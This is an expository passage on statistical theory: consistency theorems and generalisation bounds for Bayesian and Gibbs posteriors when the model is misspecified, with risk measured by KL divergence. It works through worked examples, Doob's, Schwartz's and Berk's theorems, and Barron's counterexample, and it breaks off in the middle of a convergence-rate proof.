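# Generalisation bounds for Bayesian and Gibbs posteriors when the model is wrong, with KL divergence as the measure of risk

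## Posteriors, wrong models and KL divergence as a measure of error

Bayesian inference begins with a statistical model, which is a family of probability distributions that might have produced the data, and a prior, which is a distribution of belief over that family. Bayes' rule uses the data to turn the prior into a posterior, which puts more weight on the distributions under which the data were probable. A generalisation bound for a posterior is an inequality that limits how much worse those distributions will predict new observations than the best one in the model would. The limit depends on the number of observations, the prior, and how the losses of the different distributions behave.

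The textbook justification of Bayes' rule assumes that one member of the model is the distribution that generated the data. Few applied statisticians believe this of their own models. Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that a growing sample reduces the influence of the prior but generally not the effects of a wrong model. The posterior still usually concentrates somewhere as the sample grows. To study where it concentrates, and how fast, we need a measure of how far a member of the model is from the distribution of the data. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951.

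### The posterior and the learning rate

Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be independent observations from a distribution $P$ with density $p$. The model consists of distributions $P_\theta$ with densities $p_\theta$, one for each value of a parameter $\theta$, which may be a single number, a long vector of regression coefficients or a whole function. The model is correct when some member $P_{\theta_0}$ equals $P$. When no member equals $P$, the model is misspecified. With prior density $\pi$, the posterior density is

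$$\pi(\theta\mid X_1,\dots,X_n)=\frac{\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n p_\theta(X_i)}{\int \pi(\theta')\prod_{i=1}^n p_{\theta'}(X_i)\,d\theta'}.$$

The product in the numerator is the likelihood. Now write $-\log p_\theta(x)$ for the log-loss of $\theta$ at the observation $x$. It is small where $p_\theta$ is high and large where $p_\theta$ is low. (Logarithms here are natural, and the unit is the nat; one bit is about 0.69 nats.) The likelihood is then the exponential of minus the total log-loss, and nothing in that expression requires the loss to come from a probability model. Take any loss $\ell_\theta(x)$, put a positive weight $\eta$ in front of it, and the result is the Gibbs posterior with learning rate $\eta$:

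$$\pi_\eta(\theta\mid X_1,\dots,X_n)=\frac{\pi(\theta)\exp\{-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_\theta(X_i)\}}{\int \pi(\theta')\exp\{-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_{\theta'}(X_i)\}\,d\theta'}.$$

Log-loss gives the ordinary posterior when $\eta=1$ and a tempered posterior, also called a fractional or power posterior, when $\eta$ is below 1. If one parameter value has a total loss 5 units lower than another, the data multiply the odds in its favour by $e^5\approx 148$ at $\eta=1$, and by $e^{1.25}\approx 3.5$ at $\eta=1/4$. At $\eta=0$ the posterior equals the prior.

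Why the exponential form? Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, derived it from a demand for coherence: updating on one batch of data and then on another must give the same answer as updating on both together. They found that the resulting distribution minimises, over all distributions $q$ on the parameter, the sum

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_\theta(X_i)\Big]+\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi).$$

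So the Gibbs posterior is a compromise between fitting the data and staying near the prior. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) starts from the same characterisation. The KL term in this sum compares two distributions over parameters, while the KL divergence that measures error compares two distributions over data. They are easy to confuse because both appear in the same theorems.

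The learning rate $\eta$ has a natural value only when the loss is the log-loss, because densities must integrate to one, which fixes the scale of $-\log p_\theta$. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, a 2026 paper on the decision theory of such updates, points out that for other losses the choice of $\eta$ is part of the specification of the problem. For example, recording lengths in centimetres instead of metres multiplies every squared error by 10,000. The best-fitting parameter does not change, but the Gibbs posterior at a fixed $\eta$ becomes far narrower.

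### KL divergence and the best member of a wrong model

The KL divergence between $P$ and a distribution $Q$ with density $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\left[\log\frac{p(X)}{q(X)}\right].$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is never negative, and it is zero only if $P$ and $Q$ are the same. Replacing $Q$ with $P_\theta$ and splitting the logarithm gives the expected log-loss of $\theta$ minus the expected log-loss of $P$. The second term does not depend on $\theta$, so ranking the members of a model by KL divergence from $P$ is the same as ranking them by how well they predict, on average, under log-loss.

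The member with the smallest divergence is the KL minimiser, with parameter $\theta^*$. Its divergence from $P$ is zero in a correct model and positive in a misspecified one, and no amount of data can bring the members any closer to $P$ than that. The useful yardstick is then the loss relative to $\theta^*$. At a single observation the excess loss of $\theta$ is

$$L_\theta(x)=\log\frac{p_{\theta^*}(x)}{p_\theta(x)},$$

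and its mean under $P$ is the excess KL risk. Adding and subtracting $\log p(X)$ inside the expectation shows what this mean is:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[L_\theta]=\mathbb{E}_P\left[\log\frac{p}{p_\theta}\right]-\mathbb{E}_P\left[\log\frac{p}{p_{\theta^*}}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(P,P_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(P,P_{\theta^*}).$$

If the model is correct, then $\theta^*=\theta_0$, the last term vanishes, and the excess KL risk is $\mathrm{KL}(P_{\theta_0},P_\theta)$, the divergence between the true member and a candidate. Grünwald and Mehta (2016) therefore call the excess KL risk a generalised KL divergence in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*.

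The subtraction makes sense only if the smaller divergence is finite, which Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) assume in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*. This assumption can fail in ordinary cases. For example, Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom has a mean but an infinite variance, so its divergence from every normal distribution with variance 1 is infinite, and the difference of divergences is infinity minus infinity. The mean excess loss is still finite, equal to half the squared distance between $\theta$ and the mean, so working with $L_\theta$ directly avoids the problem.

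Under misspecification the excess KL risk does not in general equal the divergence between $P_{\theta^*}$ and $P_\theta$, because the expectation is under $P$ rather than $P_{\theta^*}$. Suppose the data come from $N(0,1)$ and the model has two members, $N(-1,1)$ and $N(1,1)$. Each has divergence 1/2 from the truth, so each is a KL minimiser with zero excess KL risk, although the divergence between the two is 2. A member with small excess KL risk is therefore nearly as good as the best member, but need not be nearly the same distribution. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that with a wrong model the posterior need not converge to any limit within the set to which it shrinks. When the members of that set are equally good, this failure to converge adds no excess KL risk.

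### Why KL divergence is the natural loss for a likelihood

The posterior odds between a candidate $\theta$ and the KL minimiser equal the prior odds multiplied by $\exp\{-\eta\sum_i L_\theta(X_i)\}$. By the law of large numbers, the average $\frac1n\sum_i L_\theta(X_i)$ converges to the excess KL risk of $\theta$. If this risk is positive, the odds against $\theta$ therefore grow exponentially in $n$, at rate $\eta$ times the risk. With an excess KL risk of 0.1 and 100 observations, the odds typically grow by a factor of about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, at $\eta=1$, and about 12 at $\eta=1/4$. The likelihood favours the KL minimiser even if the statistician wants to minimise a different measure of error.

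This calculation covers one candidate at a time, but a posterior adds up the weights of infinitely many. In a rich model, some of them will fit the sample better than $\theta^*$ by luck, so convergence to the KL minimiser needs conditions beyond the law of large numbers. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, warn that the known theorems need stronger conditions when the model is wrong than when it is correct, and they report a plain linear regression in which the posterior fails to converge to the KL minimiser.

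KL divergence is also additive, so the divergence between the joint distributions of $n$ independent observations is $n$ times the divergence for one. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) prove this in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*. Dividing a bound on the loss over a whole sample by $n$ therefore gives a bound per observation.

KL divergence also doesn't depend on the parameterisation. If one statistician describes a normal distribution by its standard deviation and another by its variance, their parameter errors will differ, but they will compute the same KL divergence because it depends only on the distributions. Changing the units of the data from metres to centimetres doesn't affect it either, since this shifts every log-loss by the same constant, which cancels in the difference. Within a smooth one-parameter model, KL divergence is still simply related to parameter error.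 Van Erven and Harremoës give the limit that implies $\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta,P_{\theta'})\approx\frac12 J(\theta)(\theta-\theta')^2$ for nearby parameter values, where $J$ is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the density responds to the parameter. An error of order $1/\sqrt n$ in the parameter is thus an error of order $1/n$ in KL divergence, which is why rates in the KL literature often appear to have twice the exponent of rates for parameters.

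The remaining argument comes from forecasting. A scoring rule assigns a loss to a forecast distribution once the outcome is known, and it is proper if forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting what they believe. Some simple rules are not proper. Suppose rain has probability 0.7 and the loss is minus the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of $q$ for rain then has expected loss $-(0.3+0.4q)$, which is smallest at $q=1$, so a forecaster who believes 0.7 does best by reporting certainty. Under log-loss the best report is 0.7. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) cites José Bernardo's 1979 result that log-loss is essentially the only proper rule that depends only on the forecast density at the outcome that occurred. Under log-loss, the expected extra loss from quoting $Q$ when $P$ is right is $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$.

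### Asymmetry, infinite values and the weight of the tails

KL divergence is asymmetric, so it is not a distance in the geometric sense. Writing $N(\mu,\sigma^2)$ for a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the divergence between $N(0,4)$ and $N(0,1)$ is about 0.807 when the expectation is under the wider distribution and about 0.318 when it is under the narrower one. Using the narrow distribution to predict the wide one is the worse mistake because outcomes then occur to which the forecast gave almost no probability. If a member of the model gives zero density to a region where $P$ has positive probability, the divergence is infinite. For example, the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$ has infinite log-loss at 1.01, however well it predicts other outcomes. Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of densities, is symmetric and bounded. Its square never exceeds KL divergence,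 so a bound on KL divergence is harder to prove than the same bound on squared Hellinger distance.

Critics most dislike KL divergence's sensitivity to the tails. Suppose 99% of the data come from $N(0,1)$ and 1% from $N(100,1)$, and the model is $N(\theta,1)$. The KL minimiser is the overall mean, $\theta^*=1$, which is one standard deviation from the centre of nearly all the data. The value $\theta=0$, which most people would prefer, has an excess KL risk of half a nat. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, take this sensitivity as a reason to replace KL divergence, and they argue that the choice of divergence is a subjective part of any analysis. The usual alternatives have the same minimiser as KL divergence when the model is correct, with some loss of efficiency, but their minimisers generally differ when the model is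 wrong.

This is a fair objection to using the log-loss, but a weaker one to measuring a likelihood-based posterior in KL divergence. Such a posterior concentrates around the KL minimiser, if it concentrates anywhere, and tempering the likelihood with any $\eta>0$ leaves that target unchanged. A statistician who wants $\theta=0$ in the contaminated example therefore has to change the loss.

### One draw from the posterior, or the whole mixture

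A posterior offers two ways to predict. One can draw a single $\theta$ from it and predict with $p_\theta$. The posterior-averaged risk is the excess KL risk of that draw, averaged over the draw:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\left[\log\frac{p_{\theta^*}(X)}{p_\theta(X)}\right].$$

Or one can average the densities first and predict with the mixture, which is what Bayesians normally do. The predictive risk is the excess log-loss of the mixture:

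$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\left[\log\frac{p_{\theta^*}(X)}{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_\eta}[p_\theta(X)]}\right].$$

The posterior-averaged risk and the predictive risk differ only in whether the average over $\theta$ is taken outside or inside the logarithm. Since the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that the predictive risk is no larger than the posterior-averaged risk. Any upper bound on the posterior-averaged risk therefore also bounds the predictive risk, though it may be very loose. The posterior-averaged risk cannot be negative, because no member of the model is closer to the true distribution in KL divergence than $\theta^*$. The predictive risk can be negative, because the mixture usually lies outside the model and can be closer than $\theta^*$.

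*PAC^m-Bayes* (Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon, 2020) gives an example of how large the gap can become. The model is $N(\theta,1)$, and the data come from a 30–70 mixture of two normal distributions, each with standard deviation 2, whose centres lie 8 apart. The best single member of the model has a divergence of 10.0 bits from the truth, and the ordinary Bayesian predictive mixture, fitted to five observations, has a divergence of 9.6 bits. Yet some mixture of the same members has a divergence of zero. It spreads $\theta$ around each of the two centres with variance 3, and the members' own variance of 1 brings the total to 4, which reproduces the truth exactly. The ordinary posterior moves away from this solution as data accumulate, because it narrows towards one value of $\theta$.

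Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, states that, in general, concentrating on the KL minimiser is optimal for prediction if and only if no mixture of members comes closer to $P$ than the best single member. Correct models always satisfy this condition. For misspecified models, McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif, Frazier and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, propose posteriors designed to stay spread out. The posterior-averaged risk is still the right quantity to bound for someone who wants to know which member is best, or who will use a single draw from the posterior.

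### Bounds for a given sample size, and limits

Kleijn and van der Vaart call the posterior under a correct model consistent if, for every fixed distance $\varepsilon>0$, the posterior probability of members of the model further than $\varepsilon$ from the truth tends to zero in probability as $n$ grows. For a wrong model, they replace the truth with the KL minimiser. A convergence rate refines this by letting $\varepsilon$ shrink with $n$. Both consistency and convergence rates describe the limit, and neither gives a numerical value for the error after 100 observations.

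A finite-sample generalisation bound holds at each $n$, with a right-hand side that one can in principle write down, and it controls the risk either on average over samples or with a stated probability such as 95%. Posterior consistency alone does not guarantee a small posterior-averaged risk when the loss is unbounded, as the log-loss is. Suppose the posterior puts probability $1/n$ on a member whose excess KL risk is $n$, and the rest on $\theta^*$. The probability of the bad member tends to zero, so the posterior is consistent, but the posterior-averaged excess risk is 1 at every sample size. Showing that this average is small requires control over the excess risk of members with low posterior probability, as well as a proof that most of the posterior is near $\theta^*$.

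A bound on risk also does not provide a theory of rational belief. Bissiri and colleagues, who wanted such a theory, insist that the fact that a distribution minimises an upper bound on prediction error does not by itself justify holding it as one's belief.

### A normal model with the wrong variance

We can calculate everything exactly in the following example except the finer details of the predictive risk. The model is $N(\theta,1)$, the truth is $P=N(\mu,s^2)$, and the prior is flat, with equal density at every real $\theta$. The model is misspecified unless $s^2=1$.

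The total log-loss of $\theta$ is $\frac12\sum_i(X_i-\theta)^2$ plus a constant. Completing the square turns this into $\frac n2(\theta-\bar x)^2$ plus terms without $\theta$, where $\bar x$ is the sample mean. Multiplying by $-\eta$ and exponentiating gives the Gibbs posterior

$$N\!\left(\bar x,\ \frac{1}{\eta n}\right).$$

The KL minimiser is $\theta^*=\mu$, and the excess KL risk of any $\theta$ is

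$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(X-\theta)^2-(X-\mu)^2\big]=\tfrac12(\theta-\mu)^2.$$

Averaging over the posterior replaces $(\theta-\mu)^2$ by $(\bar x-\mu)^2+1/(\eta n)$. The sample mean has variance $s^2/n$, so a further average over samples gives the expected posterior-averaged risk:

$$\frac{s^2+1/\eta}{2n}.$$

The $s^2$ term comes from the error of the sample mean, and the $1/\eta$ term comes from the width of the posterior. In linear regression with $p$ coefficients and a fixed noise variance, Grünwald and van Ommen find that the term from the width is of order $p/(n\eta)$.

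With $s^2=4$ and $n=100$, the expected risk, averaged over samples, is $5/200=0.025$ at $\eta=1$ and $8/200=0.040$ at $\eta=1/4$. With 95% probability, $(\bar x-\mu)^2$ is at most $3.84\,s^2/n$, so the posterior-averaged risk at $\eta=1$ is below about 0.082.

The formula shows that lowering the learning rate always increases the risk in this model, but a lower rate can make the posterior's width reflect the sampling variability of the mean. The sample mean has a standard deviation of 0.2, while the ordinary posterior has one of 0.1, so its central 95% interval covers $\mu$ in only about 67% of samples. At $\eta=1/4$ the two standard deviations agree and the coverage is 95%. Jewson cautions that with several parameters a single learning rate cannot in general correct all the widths at once.

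The divergence between $P$ and the best member is $\frac12(s^2-1-\log s^2)$, or about 0.807 nats at $s^2=4$. It does not depend on $n$ or $\eta$. After 100 observations, a draw from the ordinary posterior is on average 0.832 nats from the truth, and about 97% of that comes from assuming the wrong variance.

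## 1949–2000: The classical theorems on posterior consistency

### Doob's theorem and its exceptional set

Joseph Doob published the oldest general theorem on posterior consistency in 1949, with little more than an outline of a proof. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) fills in the details. The theorem assumes only that the model is correct, that different parameters give different distributions, and that some mild measurability conditions hold. Under these assumptions, the posterior is consistent at every $\theta_0$ in a set of prior probability 1. This means that if the data come from $P_{\theta_0}$, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of $\theta_0$ tends to 1 almost surely.

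The proof treats the true parameter as a draw from the prior. The posterior probability of a set $B$ is then the conditional probability that $\theta$ lies in $B$ given the first $n$ observations. As $n$ grows, these probabilities form a bounded martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its present value. Bounded martingales converge, and this one converges to the conditional probability given the whole infinite sequence of data. The infinite sequence determines $\theta$, because the long-run frequencies of events determine $P_\theta$, and $P_\theta$ determines $\theta$. The limit is therefore 1 if $\theta$ is in $B$ and 0 if it is not. This holds with probability 1 when $\theta$ and the data are both random, so it can fail only for a set of parameters with prior probability zero.

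That exception makes the theorem's guarantee weak, because the prior determines which sets have probability zero. Barron, Schervish and Wasserman (1999), in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems*, give the extreme case of a prior with all its mass on a single density $g$. Doob's theorem applies, yet the posterior is inconsistent at every density except $g$. The theorem also gives no way to determine whether a particular parameter belongs to the exceptional set, as Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025) complain in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability*.

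The exceptional set can contain an ordinary distribution. Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, considers a parameter in $[1,2)$ with a uniform prior. For $\theta>1$ the data are uniform on $[0,2/\theta)$, and for $\theta=1$ they are uniform on $[0,1)$. If the truth is $\theta=1$, all observations are below 1 and every other $\theta$ has likelihood $(\theta/2)^n$. This increases with $\theta$, so the posterior concentrates near 2. It would be consistent at $\theta=1$ if the prior gave that point positive probability. Even under the uniform prior, however, the posterior concentrates on distributions close to the truth in KL divergence. The divergence of the uniform distribution on $[0,2/\theta)$ from the truth is $\log(2/\theta)$, and its posterior average is about $1/(n+1)$.

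Miller argues that the theorem is often reassuring enough for finite-dimensional models, because the exceptional set has zero volume if the prior density is positive everywhere. Infinite-dimensional models have no such notion of volume, and David Freedman showed in 1963 that the exceptional set can be very large even for a prior that looks sensible.

### Schwartz's theorem

Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 paper also contains a theorem about a particular true distribution $P$. Let $U$ be a neighbourhood of $P$. Her theorem has two conditions:

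- **Prior mass.** For every $\varepsilon>0$, the prior gives positive probability to the members with $\mathrm{KL}(P,P_\theta)<\varepsilon$.
- **Tests.** There are functions $\phi_n$ of the first $n$ observations, with values between 0 and 1, such that $\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_n]\to 0$ and $\sup_{P_\theta\notin U}\mathbb{E}_\theta[1-\phi_n]\to 0$.

Here $\phi_n=1$ means rejecting $P$, so a test must rarely reject $P$ when $P$ is true and rarely accept it when the truth is any member outside $U$. If both conditions hold, the posterior probability of the members outside $U$ tends to zero with probability 1.

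For the proof, write $V$ for the set of members outside $U$ and divide every likelihood by that of $P$:

$$\pi(V\mid X_1,\dots,X_n)=\frac{N_n}{D_n},\qquad N_n=\int_V\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{p_\theta(X_i)}{p(X_i)}\,d\pi(\theta),\qquad D_n=\int\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{p_\theta(X_i)}{p(X_i)}\,d\pi(\theta).$$

The prior-mass condition keeps the denominator $D_n$ from being exponentially small. For any $\tau>0$, the law of large numbers implies that the likelihood ratio of a member with divergence below $\tau/2$ eventually exceeds $e^{-\tau n}$ by an exponentially growing factor. The set of such members has positive prior probability, so by Fatou's lemma $D_n\ge e^{-\tau n}$ for all large $n$.

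The tests make the numerator exponentially small. First, they can be strengthened until both error probabilities are at most $e^{-Kn}$ for some $K>0$: split the sample into blocks, apply a fixed test to each block, and reject $P$ if the average result exceeds 1/2. Now consider the two parts of the posterior probability, $\phi_n N_n/D_n$ and $(1-\phi_n)N_n/D_n$. The part with $\phi_n$ is at most $\phi_n$, whose mean is at most $e^{-Kn}$. For the other part, multiplying by $p_\theta/p$ turns an expectation under $P$ into one under $P_\theta$, so

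$$\mathbb{E}_P[N_n(1-\phi_n)]\le\int_V\mathbb{E}_\theta[1-\phi_n]\,d\pi(\theta)\le e^{-Kn}.$$

Choosing $\tau=K/2$ in the bound on the denominator leaves a ratio of order $e^{-Kn/2}$, which tends to zero.

This change of expectation requires a correct model. In a misspecified model, the natural denominator for the likelihood ratios is $p_{\theta^*}$ rather than $p$, and the mean of $p_\theta/p_{\theta^*}$ under $P$ can exceed 1. In the earlier example with data from $N(\mu,4)$ and model $N(\theta,1)$, this mean is $e^{3/2}\approx 4.5$ for a parameter one unit from $\mu$. The expected numerator can then grow exponentially, although in this example the posterior still converges to $\theta^*$.

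The strength of the conclusion depends on the neighbourhoods. A weak neighbourhood of $P$ contains the distributions that give nearly the same averages as $P$ for a finite list of bounded continuous functions. Comparing sample averages with their expected values under $P$ gives suitable tests, so the testing condition holds automatically, as *Continuous logistic Gaussian random measure fields for spatial distributional modelling* (2021) notes. The prior-mass condition alone is therefore enough for weak consistency. Barron and colleagues object that many distributions in a weak neighbourhood do not resemble $P$ in any practical sense. A density that alternates rapidly between 0 and 2 gives almost the same averages as the uniform density, but very different predictions.

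Schwartz's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) describes a model in which the posterior is consistent even though no prior can satisfy the prior-mass condition. Uniform distributions on $[\theta,\theta+1]$ show how this can happen. Any two of them have infinite KL divergence, because each puts mass where the other has none. But with a uniform prior on $[-1,1]$ and truth $\theta=0$, the posterior is uniform on an interval around 0 with average width $2/(n+1)$. The posterior is consistent, but the KL risk averaged over it is infinite at every sample size.

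Both classical theorems are still used. *Bayesian Latent Class Regression with Interpretable Binary Profiles* (2025) uses Schwartz's theorem for two of its consistency results and Doob's for a third. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) extends Schwartz's approach to generalised posteriors, proving a related theorem with a different condition in place of the tests.

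### Berk's theorem for wrong models

Berk's 1966 paper dropped the assumption that the model is correct. It showed that, under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set he called the asymptotic carrier. When the prior covers the whole model, this is the set of KL minimisers. Berk himself noted the connection with KL divergence, as *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) points out. Peter Huber's better-known work on maximum likelihood with wrong models appeared a year after Berk's paper.

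The conditions are of the kind familiar from consistency proofs for maximum likelihood, and a simple version shows what they do. Suppose that

- the parameter set is compact (for example, closed and bounded in Euclidean space);
- $\log p_\theta(x)$ is continuous in $\theta$ for every $x$;
- $|\log p_\theta(x)|\le M(x)$ for all $\theta$, where $M(X)$ has a finite mean under $P$;
- the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of some KL minimiser.

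Continuity, compactness and the bound $M$ give a uniform law of large numbers, so the average excess loss $\frac1n\sum_i L_\theta(X_i)$ converges to the excess KL risk $R(\theta)$ uniformly in $\theta$. Outside any open neighbourhood of the set of minimisers, compactness keeps $R(\theta)$ above some $c>0$. For large $n$, every parameter outside the neighbourhood therefore has a likelihood ratio against $\theta^*$ of at most $e^{-3cn/4}$, while every parameter with $R(\theta)<c/4$ has a ratio of at least $e^{-cn/2}$. Since the set where $R(\theta)<c/4$ has positive prior probability, the posterior probability outside the neighbourhood is at most a constant times $e^{-cn/4}$. A learning rate $\eta>0$ multiplies every exponent by $\eta$ and leaves the set of minimisers unchanged.

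If the parameter set is not compact, a further condition is needed to keep distant parameters from fitting the data too well. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gives conditions for the posterior to converge to a single point and finds that it does so for exponential families, such as normal distributions with a known variance, under mild assumptions.

The posterior can fail to settle when there are several minimisers, as in a two-coin model that Grünwald and van Ommen discuss. One coin has a probability of heads of 0.2 and the other 0.8. If the real coin is fair, each has a divergence of about 0.22 nats from the truth. With equal prior odds, each head multiplies the odds for the 0.8 coin by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so the log-odds follow a random walk. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least 4 in about 76% of samples, which puts the odds at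 256 to 1 or more in favour of one coin. Such odds are not evidence that one coin is better, because the favoured coin keeps changing with further tosses.

### Barron's counterexample

Berk's argument depends on a uniform law of large numbers. Very rich models may not satisfy one, and then the posterior can be inconsistent even though the model is correct and the prior gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the truth. Andrew Barron constructed an example in a 1988 technical report, and he and his colleagues published it in their 1999 paper.

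The truth is the uniform distribution on $[0,1)$. Half of the prior goes to smooth densities

$$f_\theta(x)=\exp\{-\theta+\sqrt{2\theta}\,\Phi^{-1}(x)\},\qquad 0\le\theta\le1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The divergence of $f_\theta$ from the uniform density is exactly $\theta$. The prior density for $\theta$ is proportional to $e^{-1/\theta}$, which is tiny near zero but positive, so Schwartz's prior-mass condition holds.

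The other half of the prior goes to step densities. For each whole number $N$, divide $[0,1)$ into $2N^2$ equal intervals, choose half of them, and let the density be 2 on the chosen intervals and 0 on the rest. The prior gives each $N$ a weight proportional to $1/N^2$ and shares it equally among all the possible choices. Write $h$ for Hellinger distance, with

$$h^2(P,Q)=\int(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2.$$

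Every step density then lies at Hellinger distance $h=\sqrt{2-\sqrt2}\approx0.77$ from the truth, out of a maximum of $\sqrt2$, and its KL divergence is infinite.

The posterior prefers such densities because some of them fit the observations much better than the uniform density does. Given $n$ observations and a fine enough partition, a fraction of roughly $2^{-n}$ of the step densities have all the observations on their high intervals. Each of these has likelihood $2^n$, so the average likelihood at that $N$ is close to 1, which is the likelihood of the uniform density. Adding up the weights for $N\ge n$ gives at least a constant times $1/n$.

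The smooth densities do much worse, because the prior gives so little weight to small values of $\theta$. If $\sum_i\Phi^{-1}(X_i)\le0$, their total is at most a constant times

$$\max_\theta \exp\{-1/\theta-n\theta\}=e^{-2\sqrt n}.$$

With 100 observations, half of all samples satisfy this inequality, and in those samples the posterior odds in favour of the step densities exceed 300,000 to 1.

Barron and colleagues show that the posterior probability of the step densities comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often, because the sum is non-positive infinitely often. This probability in fact tends to 1, because by the law of the iterated logarithm the sum is at most of order $\sqrt{n\log\log n}$, which is too small to offset the factor $e^{-2\sqrt n}$. The posterior therefore concentrates at distance $\sqrt{2-\sqrt2}$ from the truth. It is still weakly consistent, as Schwartz's theorem guarantees,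 because it moves to step densities on ever finer partitions. The posterior-averaged KL risk is infinite at every sample size.

Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, argue that practitioners need not worry about this kind of failure. They describe Barron's example as the only known case of Hellinger inconsistency when the prior-mass condition holds, and they prove that the same model is consistent at every member except the uniform density. They also give a necessary condition for such inconsistency, provided that the posterior does not drift to ever larger likelihood ratios per observation. The posterior must repeatedly put non-negligible weight on densities whose likelihood ratio against the truth is about $e^{\gamma n}$ for some $\gamma>0$, and the prior probability of those densities must be about $e^{-\gamma n}$. In Barron's example $\gamma=\log2$.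 Less prior mass would leave these densities with negligible posterior weight, and more would make the average likelihood ratio too large. Since the likelihood ratio involves the true density, Bariletto and Walker conclude that only someone who knew the truth could build such a prior.

Their argument is persuasive for correct models but has no bearing on wrong ones. They also observe that the step densities average exactly to the uniform density under the prior, and that with positive probability the posterior predictive mixture must approach the truth in Hellinger distance, at least along a subsequence of sample sizes. The mixture can be close to the truth even when every density drawn from the posterior is far from it.

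The 1999 paper also gives a condition that rules out the problem. For each $n$ there must be a set of densities that holds all but an exponentially small part of the prior. Every density in the set must lie below at least one of a finite collection of functions, each with an integral barely above 1, and the logarithm of the number of functions needed may grow only as a small multiple of $n$. Together with the prior-mass condition, this gives Hellinger consistency with probability 1.

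The extra requirement on the prior can be severe. A Pólya tree prior builds a random density by repeatedly halving intervals and splitting each interval's probability between its halves according to a beta distribution whose parameters both equal $a_k$ at level $k$. Large values of $a_k$ make nearly equal splits likely. If the truth has finite KL divergence from the prior's average distribution, $a_k=k^3$ is enough for the prior-mass condition, but Barron and colleagues use $a_k=8^k$ to verify their full set of conditions.

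### A theorem on convergence rates

In *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions*, Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart (2000) used these ideas to prove a theorem on convergence rates for correct models. Let $\varepsilon_n\to0$ with $n\varepsilon_n^2\to\infty$, let $C>0$ be a constant, and let $\mathcal P_n$ be subsets of the model. The theorem assumes the following.

1. **Prior mass:** $\pi\big(\mathrm{KL}(P,P_\theta)\le\varepsilon_n^2,\ \mathbb{E}_P[(\log p/p_\theta)^2]\le\varepsilon_n^2\big)\ge e^{-Cn\varepsilon_n^2}$.
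2. **Entropy:** $\mathcal P_n$ contains at most $e^{n\varepsilon_n^2}$ distributions that are all at least $\varepsilon_n$ apart in Hellinger distance.
3. **Remaining mass:** the prior probability outside $\mathcal P_n$ is at most $e^{-(C+4)n\varepsilon_n^2}$.

Then, for a large enough constant $M$, the posterior probability of members at Hellinger distance $M\varepsilon_n$ or more from $P$ tends to zero in probability.

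The prior-mass condition matches the entropy condition. If about $e^{n\varepsilon_n^2}$ balls of radius $\varepsilon_n$ cover the model and the prior spreads its mass evenly, each ball receives about $e^{-n\varepsilon_n^2}$, which is roughly the mass that the prior-mass condition requires near the truth. In Barron's example, the smooth densities near the truth receive far less. Those within $\varepsilon^2$ of the truth in KL divergence have prior mass of about $e^{-1/\varepsilon^2}$, which meets the condition only if $\varepsilon_n$ is at least of order $n^{-1/4}$. The entropy and remaining-mass conditions then fail because of the step densities.

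The proof has the same two halves as Schwartz's, but the neighbourhood now shrinks as the sample grows, and this is why the condition limits a second moment. Let $\nu$ be the prior restricted to the neighbourhood in the prior-mass condition and rescaled to total probability 1. By Jensen's inequality,

$$\log\int\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{p_\theta(X_i)}{p(X_i)}\,d\nu(\theta)\ \ge\ -\sum_{i=1}^n Z_i,\qquad Z_i=\int\log\frac{p(X_i)}{p_\theta(X_i)}\,d\nu(\theta).$$

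The $Z_i$ are independent. Their mean is at most $\varepsilon_n^2$ because of the limit on KL divergence, and their variance is at most $\varepsilon_n^2$ because of the limit on the second moment. The sum can exceed $2n\varepsilon_n^2$ only by being at least $n\varepsilon_n^2$ above its mean, so Chebyshev's inequality gives

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_i Z_i\ge 2n\varepsilon_n^2\Big)\le\frac{n\varepsilon_n^2}{(n\varepsilon_n^2)^2}=\frac1{n\varepsilon_n^2}\to0.$$

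With probability tending to 1, the denominator is therefore at least $e^{-2n\varepsilon_n^2}$ times the prior mass of the neighbourhood, or $e^{-(C+2)n\varepsilon_n^2}$.

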